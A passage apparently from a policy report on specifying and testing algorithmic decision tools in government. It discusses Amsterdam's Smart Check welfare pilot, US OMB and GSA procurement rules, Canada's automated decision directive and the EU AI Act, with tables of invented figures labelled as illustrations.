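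Without a standard, people could read the same results differently. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team did not see that as a reason to abandon the model, and wanted perhaps 12 more months to test and improve it. The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the pilot "yielded positive results based on the chosen evaluation metrics" and says the project ended because of the city council's concerns. When the city last changed the register entry, in September 2025, it still listed more equal treatment and greater effectiveness among the model's advantages.

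The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the contract with Deloitte. The total is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work. The projected saving of €2.4 million a year was more than four times the estimated spending, so another year of testing could have looked cheap to anyone who still believed the projection. Groot Wassink refused, but a different official might have agreed, and no written rule seems to have prevented it.

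### The missing comparison group

Lighthouse Reports says that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article says instead that a person reviewed the same applications. Both may be describing the arrangement in the register entry, under which staff checked the applications the model had flagged. Such a check shows whether a flag was right, but not which applications a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

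The city could still compare the pilot with its caseworkers' earlier record, and apparently did. But the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, and more of them may have made mistakes. The comparison was even weaker for bias, because caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the groups that did worse in the pilot. The city therefore could not tell whether the model was more or less biased than the caseworkers would have been with the same applicants.

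A better pilot would have had caseworkers and the model each select from all 1,600 applications, without seeing the other's choices. Investigators would then have examined everything that either had flagged, without knowing which had flagged it. With invented results, the count might look like this:

| Flagged by | Applications | Serious error found | No serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | 34 | 28 |
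| Model only | 118 | 47 | 71 |
| Caseworker only | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| Neither | 1,370 | Unknown | Unknown |

Here the model flags 180 applications and is right about 81 of them, or 45 per cent. The caseworkers flag 112 and are right about 52, or 46 per cent. As in Amsterdam, the model leads to more investigations with almost no change in accuracy. But the city would also know that the model had found 47 errors that caseworkers missed, had missed 18 that they found, and had led to 39 more unjustified investigations. It could then decide whether the extra errors found were worth the extra investigations, or raise the threshold until the model flagged 112 applications and compare again. It could also break down each row by sex and nationality to see whose selection was more biased.

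To estimate what the model and the caseworkers both missed, investigators would need to look at a random sample of the 1,370 remaining applications. The main drawback of this design is that it leads to more investigations than either method alone, 230 in this example, not counting the random sample. A city that finds this unacceptable can assign each application at random to the model or to a caseworker. The test then doesn't double anyone's chance of being investigated, but the city needs more applications to detect the same difference.

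The missing comparison also mattered after the pilot ended, when Amsterdam returned to selection by caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had biases of its own. The city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times when the journalists published. A failed pilot should not exempt the old process from scrutiny, and a specification can require the agency to test that process by the same measures.

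### Criteria for a pilot like Amsterdam's

Each of the city's aims could have become a criterion. The amounts here are invented:

| Aim | The pilot fails if |
|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | The model flags more than 90 applications for every 100 that caseworkers flag |
| More of them justified | The share of flags that lead to a serious error is less than 5 percentage points above the caseworkers' share |
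| No bias | The model wrongly flags any listed group more than 1.2 times as often as its comparison group |
| Better than caseworkers | The model finds fewer serious errors than caseworkers find in the same applications |

In the invented pilot above, the model would pass the third test but fail the first two, so the agency would not deploy it. In the real pilot, women were 1.22 times as likely as men to receive a wrong flag, which would fail the third test under a limit of 1.2 but pass under a limit of 1.25. There is no obvious technical reason to prefer either limit, so the agency has to choose one before it sees the result.

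The specification has to list the groups to be compared, because a city that doesn't plan to compare parents with other applicants may never do so. However, a longer list makes a failure by chance more likely. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for eight characteristics. If a fair model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of eight independent comparisons, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one. The buyer can allow for this by running a larger pilot, or by requiring a second sample to confirm a narrow failure before it counts.

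The specification should also state what happens when the result is uncertain. De Koning remarked that the city could not rule out discrimination, and small pilots often end with this kind of uncertainty. For a tool that can trigger an investigation of someone's home and bank account, an uncertain result should count as a failure. Extending the pilot should then require the same approval as starting a new one, with a fixed end date and a budget.

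The specification should set separate criteria for the *shadow run*, which the tool must meet before a live pilot begins. If the developers change the model afterwards, the specification should require a new shadow run on applications they have not used before. The buyer should use the shadow run to find any bias that old applications can reveal. A live pilot is still useful for learning what a shadow run can't show, such as how staff respond to the flags and how long investigations take.

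Unlike most buyers, Amsterdam owned the model, so it could inspect the code, reweight the data and stop without breaking a contract. A buyer that does not own the model would need the vendor to supply scores for every application, including those the tool did not flag, and to accept that a failed pilot ends the purchase without further payment.

### Whether to hold the trial at all

City employees first presented their plan for the experiment to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, and the council's comments led them to drop age and several other variables. After two more meetings, the council was still opposed. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council called scoring every applicant "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member,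 later recalled that everyone had been against the experiment.

De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that its members were very scared of another scandal. That may describe the mood fairly, but it doesn't answer the argument about proportion. A better answer is that the model looked for mistakes as well as fraud, and that caseworkers were already checking every application and sending innocent people to investigators, which would have happened to fewer people if the model had worked.

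The council's objection applies more strongly to the live pilot than to the shadow run, which affected no applicant's benefits and exposed the caseworkers' bias. But a shadow run still uses people's personal data, and it can build momentum for a live trial. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, which no pilot can settle, however good its results. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply, which might send an unnecessary letter to someone it wrongly flagged.

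Officials may also misjudge how the people affected view AI decisions. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers asked whether participants would accept a faster benefit decision by AI if it raised the risk of a wrongful refusal by 5 to 30 per cent. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The prospect of an appeal to a human official changed opinions only slightly. The choices were hypothetical and the participants lived in other countries, but the findings are a reason not to treat the opposition in Amsterdam as one committee's emotional reaction.

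Consulting such a group doesn't give it power to decide. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents the project as an example of participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input", without mentioning that the council had asked the city to stop. The elected city council had little more influence. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them. She and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

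If a tool can lead to investigations of citizens, the specification should therefore name who may refuse a trial and require their decision before developers begin testing. Amsterdam's city council could have voted in March 2022, when the Participation Council sent its letter. The first results came two months later, so council members would have had to decide whether they wanted such a tool at all before anyone could tell them how well it worked.

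## What United States federal purchasing rules require, and what buyers do

Amsterdam decided how to test Smart Check, but a US federal agency buying a similar model would have to follow two memoranda. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sent them to agencies on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), covers the use of AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers its purchase. Both aim to speed up adoption. In the White House announcement (2025), a federal technology official blamed slow progress largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The memoranda do not bind states, counties or cities, so they would not apply to Michigan's unemployment agency or the Allegheny hotline.

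### When AI counts as high-impact

Most of M-25-21's safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, employment and government services. OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services, assessing patients' risks, allocating care under public insurance and predicting reoffending. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

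OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a decision-support tool can meet the definition even if a person signs off on each decision. It is less clear when a tool's output counts as "a principal basis" for a decision. Judging by the rise in investigations after its launch, the Allegheny score changed the outcome of roughly one top-ranked report in eight, and it could be argued either way whether that makes the score a principal basis.

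M-25-22's footnote on the definition refers to "the primary basis" for a decision, although it claims to use M-25-21's meaning. The footnote's wording is narrower, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. An agency that relied on it might therefore classify a tool as ordinary when buying it and discover before deployment that the stricter rules apply. Using M-25-21's broader wording from the start is safer.

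The definition of AI has a larger gap. It covers very simple models, probably including a logistic regression like the first Epic sepsis model, but excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". MiDAS followed logic trees that Michigan's staff had written. A federal agency could buy a similar system today and use it to accuse people of fraud without having to apply any of M-25-21's safeguards, though other laws would still apply. A governance specification should therefore cover any software that scores, ranks or recommends, whether or not it counts as AI.

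### From first requirements to contract

Suppose a federal benefits office wants a model to select claims for fraud checks. If it issues the solicitation on or after 30 September 2025, M-25-22 applies to the resulting contract. While defining what it needs, the office must convene a team from different departments, list the likely risks, and decide, as far as practicable, whether the purchase is likely to involve high-impact AI. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of high-impact uses, so the office should expect the purchase to qualify.

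This early determination affects what the office can ask of vendors. The office must disclose in the solicitation, when practicable, that the planned use is high-impact. It must also tell vendors which documents they will have to supply, such as a description detailed enough for an impact assessment. A vendor that considers its training data secret then learns about the requirement before setting a price.

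When offers arrive, the office must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". This goes further than the live demonstrations that some cities score, in which the vendor usually chooses the examples. M-25-22 also recommends trying products earlier, during market research, in conditions close to how staff will use them.

The contract must allow the office to monitor and evaluate the tool regularly, for instance every quarter. For independent evaluations, the office must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble real cases, and the vendor should not be able to see it. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. If the office lets the vendor run the tests instead, it must watch closely and get enough detail to verify the results. Such terms would have helped the city that had to invent its own metrics for a gunshot detector.

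M-25-21 allows an agency that can't inspect the code to send evaluation data to the vendor and get results back. The office could satisfy both this rule and the one about keeping the data from the vendor, at least in spirit, by sending, say, 2,000 closed claims without the investigators' findings, collecting the scores and counting the errors itself. It would need different claims for the next test, since the vendor would have seen these.

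Other useful terms are optional. Vought encourages agencies to make vendors correct "behavior defined as unacceptable", meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and return to the old version if the new one falls short. The memorandum leaves it to the agency to define the unacceptable behaviour and set the standards.

### Safeguards before and during use

The office must complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact tool. The assessment covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit, how it compares with the existing process, the quality of the data, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

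The requirement to compare the tool with the existing process is valuable, since Amsterdam's pilot suffered from the lack of such a comparison. But the assessment is due before deployment, not before award, so the office may already have signed a contract when the reviewer objects. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to work out when in a purchase to do these assessments.

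M-25-21 also requires testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, training for operators, and human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but it doesn't define "suitable". An agency could train its staff, give them an override button and still discipline them for using it, as the plaintiffs allege UnitedHealth did, without clearly violating the memorandum's wording.

Agencies must give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency may use its existing appeals process. Michigan had one throughout the MiDAS period, but many of the accused never saw the notices. OMB advises against placing unnecessary burdens on people who appeal, but an agency can follow that advice and still send notices to old addresses.

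If a high-impact use does not follow the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. The memorandum provides for waivers but not extensions, so since that date a high-impact tool without the required safeguards should be either off or covered by a waiver. Agencies had to be ready to report their compliance records to OMB, for example in a periodic review or the annual inventory of AI uses, but did not have to publish them. An outsider checking whether a particular tool met the deadline has to start with that inventory and the published summaries of waivers, and may not find an answer there.

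A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make this decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it still holds. The second ground is broad, because almost any safeguard impedes operations to some extent. Publishing a summary with reasons is probably the main restraint on its use.

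Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let participants opt out where possible. Some exemption makes sense because an agency can't know everything about a tool before trying it. But a live pilot can lead to real investigations, as Amsterdam's could, and the rules set no numerical limit on a pilot's size or length. A benefits office could therefore score thousands of claims before anyone had completed an impact assessment. The office can avoid this risk by first running the tool without using its output, then applying all the safeguards as soon as the output can affect a claimant.

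### The GSA clause and the right to suspend

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has drafted its own contract language for AI. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It would have governed data rights, disclosure, security and performance, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Companies objected to its breadth, and in June GSA (2026) asked for comments on a version limited to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the change in detail.

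GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation for a whole class of contracts. It took effect on 19 October and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when an LLM is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause overrides the vendor's commercial terms. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that contractors can be responsible for meeting it even when another company controls the underlying model.

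Because the clause applies only to LLMs, it leaves out many decision-support tools. It would cover an LLM that reads a claimant's file and recommends a decision, but not the first Epic sepsis model or Smart Check. If the benefits office buys a conventional fraud score, which can do just as much harm as an LLM, it has to negotiate its own protections.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the June version allowed the government to suspend use of a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". Under the final version, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". This is better for the buyer, because an official with doubts can suspend use without first showing the vendor that the model performs poorly. But the June wording hinted at a reason for suspending use and a condition for resuming it, and the final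 wording includes neither.

Unlike a pause trigger, a right to suspend does not oblige a named person to act. Michigan's agency could have switched off automatic fraud findings at any point in the 22 months before it did. An agency that relies on the clause still has to write down which event requires suspension, who must order it, and whether the agency keeps paying in the meantime. It also has to plan for the cost of removing the model. If it terminates the contract because of the vendor's failings, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25 per cent of the order's value, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

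The vendor must report a material change within seven calendar days if the change materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate. An office that processes 500 claims each working day could put 2,500 through the altered model before the notice is due. Reporting also depends on the vendor recognising that the change has made the model worse, and better average performance could hide a decline for one group of claimants. The office should therefore keep rescoring its own test cases.

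MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* quotes a requirement for "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". When a model retrieves documents or works in several steps, the vendor must provide a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail. These records could help a supervisor understand why employees did or didn't depart from a recommendation. They summarize what the system did but do not explain the model's internal reasoning.

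Much of the argument over the clause was about political bias. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and OMB's memorandum M-26-04 applies that order to purchasing. The June draft of the clause contained detailed duties based on the principles. The final clause calls instead for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what this phrase meant. The phrase defines an unacceptable outcome poorly, because two examiners could disagree about whether the same answer contained such content. A benefits office could specify an outcome that is easier to count, such as a summary that misstates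 the claimant's income.

### The rules and the six elements

The table compares the rules with the six elements of a governance specification. The entries for the clause are based on accounts from the trade press and law firms.

| Element | OMB memoranda | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Demand a stated purpose and expected benefit for high-impact AI; leave out weights and horizon | Leaves it to the agency |
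| Unacceptable outcome | Permit the agency to define one and make the vendor correct it | Permits tests for bias, safety and truthfulness; sets no ceiling |
| Unsafe proxy metric | Demand care in choosing metrics for incentive payments; contain no list of forbidden proxies | Leaves it out |
| Override authority | Demand suitable human oversight; leave the agency to say who may override and when | Demands the technical means |
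| Pause trigger | Demand an end to non-compliant use; leave out thresholds for poor results | Permits suspension at any time; requires it at none |
| Pilot-failure criterion | Leave it out, and exempt qualifying pilots from the minimum practices | Leaves it out |

The OMB memoranda's strongest requirements concern the tool's objective, but an agency can meet them with a broad statement of purpose. If the stated purpose is "reduce improper payments," a tool that falsely accuses people might appear to serve it when those people do not appeal. M-25-21 also would not have specifically required anyone to justify the liver score's five-year horizon.

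M-25-21 comes closest to addressing proxies where it calls for impact assessments that use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". The algorithm that predicted medical cost would arguably have met this standard, because cost is a real outcome. The wording doesn't require anyone to ask whether cost was the outcome that mattered for choosing patients.

The duty to stop has a similar weakness. It mainly concerns missing safeguards, so a federal hospital system could keep a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases if it had tested the model, documented the result and accepted the risk. M-25-21 also requires a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not "performing at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate. Unless it sets a number, it can change its mind after each bad result. Vought also recommends criteria for retiring a tool, where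 practicable, and an agency could include its thresholds in those criteria.

These rules allow federal buyers to write a complete governance specification but don't require it, though the impact assessment is an obvious document to attach one to. An agency can comply with most of the provisions without committing to any numerical threshold for failure.

### What buyers learn from vendors

The most detailed evidence about American buyers comes from local government. The city reviewers whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed did not typically ask whether a tool's predictions were valid. Kuehnert and colleagues examined the information vendors supply when a government does ask. Two researchers scored the 39 AI FactSheets on a scale published by the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and spent months attending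 meetings of the coalition that created the FactSheet.

The researchers also found little information about how vendors govern their own products. Many vendors left the form's responsible AI field blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was "in progress". Ten vendors named the type of training data they had used, such as old permit files, but they rarely said where it came from. Some gave an overall result, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same cases.

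The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors saw the form partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers were content with that. A finance specialist in a small city wanted to know whether a product solved the problem and did not want technical detail. Others wanted evidence on training data and bias, which the completed forms seldom contained. The coalition mainly checked whether vendors had filled in the form, not whether their answers were accurate. Agencies then relied instead on security certificates, which can show that a company protects its data but not that its model ranks claims correctly.

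A form can still lead to a useful conversation. One privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship" with the agency. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that disclosure works best as a first step, followed by discussion and independent testing. That seems right, but a friendly relationship can make it harder to reject the product. A buyer who has already written down the acceptable error rate can be open with the vendor without negotiating that standard.

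The buyer can also use the specification to ask precise questions when a vendor's answer is vague. For example, a vendor that reports 90 per cent accuracy should say how many cases it tested, how many actually had the problem, and how many of those the tool missed.

The participants came from organisations involved with the coalition or from agencies evaluating AI, so they were probably more interested in oversight than the average buyer. The study also concerns a voluntary, mostly public form, and vendors may reveal more in a confidential bid, particularly to a federal agency offering a large contract. Still, the findings support M-25-22's insistence on testing with the agency's own data. A small city may not have the staff to assemble such data, but some of the coalition's more than 600 member organisations could share test cases for products that many of them buy.

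### Do detailed requirements exclude better products?

The Epic sepsis model supports the World Economic Forum's warning that a detailed design can exclude better products. A hospital that required a logistic regression with fixed weights in 2018 would have ruled out the more flexible, better-performing method that Epic adopted four years later. Answering long lists of requirements also costs money, which favours large companies with staff who write bids. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the GSA clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

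These are arguments for outcome-based contracts, and Vought strongly encourages agencies to use them. A traditional statement of work lists the tasks the vendor must perform. With a statement of objectives, the buyer describes the results it needs and vendors propose how to achieve them. The contract can then tie payment to performance.

Most of a governance specification fits this approach. The objective function is an exact statement of the desired result. Unacceptable outcomes and pilot-failure criteria also concern results, and the vendor may choose how to avoid those outcomes and pass the pilot. Override authority and pause triggers mostly govern the buyer's own staff, though the vendor has to supply logs and a way to switch the tool off. This excludes products without those features, but a tool that can't be stopped is poorly suited to making decisions about people's benefits.

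The list of forbidden proxies conflicts with the approach because it restricts how vendors build the product. A hospital that forbids total cost as a prediction target excludes every model trained to predict it, even one that a vendor has corrected to identify sick patients fairly. A buyer with a good independent measure can reduce the conflict by specifying a test instead of a prohibition. For example, it could accept any target as long as Black and white patients with the same score differ, on average, by no more than a quarter of a chronic condition. Without such a measure, the prohibition is justified despite the conflict, since the buyer has no other way to notice the harm.

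Outcome-based contracts also need limits. Suppose a benefits office has 600 simple claims that take 20 days each and 400 complicated ones that take 60. It promises the vendor a bonus for reducing the median wait, the time by which half the claims are finished, by a quarter. The vendor's software moves simple claims to the front, so they now take 5 days and the complicated ones take 70. The median falls from 20 days to 5, and the vendor earns its bonus, although 400 people wait longer than before. If the contract also says that no claim may wait more than 65 days, the vendor has to speed up simple claims without delaying complicated ones past that limit, but can still choose how to do it.

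M-25-22 addresses part of this problem. Before offering incentives, agencies must carefully consider whether their metrics are tied to the results they want and can measure performance at the outset. But because useful metrics can be hard to define before the solicitation, the memo recommends negotiating a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how the agency will check performance. Vendors know a lot about what their products can measure, so the office can reasonably let them help decide how to count false accusations. The office should decide on its own how many it will tolerate, and put that number in the solicitation.

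### When AI arrives without a purchase

Purchasing rules work poorly when a supplier activates AI under an existing contract, because there is no new purchase. For example, a supplier might add a button that ranks applicants to a personnel system that a federal agency bought in 2023 to store job applications. The agency would issue no solicitation and pay nothing extra, so its purchasing staff would have no reason to review the change. One vendor in the FactSheet study said only that its updates happen "frequently".

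M-25-22 applies to an older contract only when the agency exercises an option to renew or extend it. For new contracts, agencies "should consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features. The memorandum also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The agency decides whether a product qualifies by considering whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. A popular personnel system might meet both criteria and be exempt, even if it includes a ranking feature.

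M-25-21 is more useful here because it covers both new and existing AI that an agency uses, and applies to the AI function within a larger system. It lists screening job applicants as a presumed high-impact use. If the ranking becomes a principal basis for choosing whom to interview, the agency should need an impact assessment, testing and human oversight, even though it never bought a ranking tool. These duties help only if someone knows that recruiters have started using the ranking feature.

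The GSA clause partly closes the gap for LLMs. It expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, but not products in which the LLM is incidental. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and GSA plans to change its large catalogue of standing supply contracts in bulk. However, vendors must report only changes that make a model worse, and a vendor is unlikely to describe a new ranking feature that way.

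The buyer's specification can treat switching on such a feature as a deployment. The contract would require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of any function that scores, ranks or recommends, and to deliver it switched off. Within the agency, only a named official could turn it on, after settling the same six elements as for a new tool and running a pilot. If an existing contract lacks these terms, the agency can ask for them at renewal. Until then, the system's administrator, who sees the settings screen and the release notes, can check both for new features each month, which would take about an hour. If the administrator finds that the ranking button is already active, the agency should switch it off and have someone read, without the ranking, the applications that recruiters rejected while it was on.

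## What Canadian, British and European rules and the IEEE standard require

A Canadian federal department that found such a ranking button in its personnel system would have to assess it before recruiters used it, even though it had bought nothing new. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists résumé screening among the uses the directive covers, and it treats an upgrade to a system's analytical functions as grounds for a new assessment. Canada's directive, the EU's AI Act, British guidance and an IEEE purchasing standard each call for parts of a governance specification, but they leave most of the numbers for others to set, often the seller in the EU.

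### What Canada's directive covers

The directive took effect in 2019 and applies to systems that federal departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, amended it on 24 June 2025. Systems from before that date had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a consulting company. The directive does not apply to provinces, cities or the Canada Revenue Agency, which Button calls one of the country's largest users of automated decisions.

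The directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. Besides AI, it covers software that follows written rules if that software replaces or assists human judgement, but not a simple age check set by regulation. It would therefore have covered MiDAS, which replaced an examiner's judgement about intent. The American federal memoranda leave out software like MiDAS.

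The Canadian rules also cover pilots once their output contributes to decisions about real clients. They would have required Amsterdam to complete an impact assessment before the live pilot of Smart Check, but probably not before the shadow run.

A department doesn't need a new assessment when it retrains a model without significantly changing how the system works. That is reasonable for routine maintenance, but somebody has to test the retrained model to know whether the change is significant.

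### From answers to a level

Departments measure a system's risk with a questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The mitigation questions cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal.

The risk points add up to a raw score, R. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, it multiplies R by 0.85. Otherwise R stays as it is. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

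| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose that a benefits department wants to buy a model that selects claims for fraud checks. These points are invented:

| Risk area | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
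| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| **Total** | **169** | **96** |

With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction, so its score is 96 / 169, or 57 per cent, and the system is at Level III. One more mitigation point lowers the score to 81.6 / 169, or 48 per cent, which puts the system at Level II.

That one point matters because the duties differ. The April 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set them as follows:

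| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
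| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At Level III, then, a person would have to make the final decision on each claim, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, would have to approve the system. At Level II, the software could decide alone. The 2025 amendment replaced this text, so a department should check the current version for its exact duties. According to Button, the amended rules still require human involvement from Level III up, but also require a deputy minister's approval at Level II.

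The questionnaire's second weakness is that the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but on risk questions it makes a system look less risky when the department knows less about it. If the vendor refused to explain its training data and the department therefore scored 18 instead of 30 on the data questions, the raw score would fall to 84, or just under 50 per cent. That would put the system at Level II even without a deduction. A department can avoid this by requiring vendors to answer the relevant questions in order to bid.

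One published assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37. The 15 per cent deduction lowered the raw score to 46, which is Level II. The assessment used an earlier questionnaire with a different maximum, so its score is not out of 169. It seems to concern an AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases that is listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps staff prioritise active claims gave a score of 30, which is Level I, so the department needed no expert review and did not have to notify clients.

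### Assessment before launch, not before purchase

A department should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, when it publishes the final result. From Level II upwards, it must also publish the expert review, or a summary of it, before production. According to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), the reviewers examine both the impact assessment and the technical soundness of the system.

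None of these deadlines depends on the date of the contract. Only legal advice, which a department must seek at the concept stage, clearly comes before a purchase. A department that buys a finished product could therefore sign the contract before discovering that the system is at Level IV and needs the Treasury Board's approval. It would be safer to complete the first questionnaire before issuing the solicitation, state the expected level in the solicitation, and make payment depend on approval to operate.

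The contract also needs more than the directive requires. Under the 2023 text, the government kept the right to access and test proprietary software when necessary for a specific audit, investigation or court case. That right would not clearly cover a monthly check of error rates, so a department that wants one has to negotiate for it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. Even this draft did not set the number of overrides at which somebody must act.

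Enforcement is fairly weak. Departments score themselves, and Button notes that no independent body enforces the directive. The Treasury Board can impose consequences under the Financial Administration Act, but Mabkhout argues in the law journal *Lex Electronica* that government directives are not truly binding in law. They bind officials as internal policy, which may not help someone asking a court to overturn a decision.

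### The EU AI Act: duties for seller and buyer

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between a "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses it. In most purchases the vendor is the provider and the buyer is the deployer. As Yorke explains in *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a public body can be both, for example when it builds a classifier on a purchased model and puts the classifier into service under its own name. Amsterdam would have been both provider and deployer of Smart Check.

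The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Like the American memoranda, the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a system like MiDAS could be exempt from these duties in Europe too.

The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand to suit the intended purpose. One such threshold might be that the model wrongly flags no more than 10 per cent of sound claims. The provider's instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

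This is stronger than anything in the Canadian directive, because the law requires a pass mark to be set before testing. But the vendor sets it, so a product could comply fully with the Act and still be unacceptable to the buyer. If a benefits office receives 20,000 valid claims a year, a vendor's limit of 10 per cent on wrongful flags would allow 2,000 valid claims to be flagged each year. An office that could tolerate only 800 would need a limit of 4 per cent.

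The Act also requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, depart from its output and stop it. The buyer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that punishes staff for departing from a forecast, as the plaintiffs allege UnitedHealth did, has arguably not given them that authority.

Two further duties of the buyer come close to elements of a governance specification:

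- *Suspension.* The buyer must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the authorities.
- *Fundamental-rights assessment.* Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, a public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the risks materialise.

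The second duty, the fundamental-rights assessment, would be a natural place to write down unacceptable outcomes and pause triggers. But like Canada's questionnaire, it is due before use, and the buyer may already have paid by then. The buyer can also describe a risk of wrongful accusation in the assessment without stating how many wrongful accusations are too many.

### New dates and a contract to cover the gap

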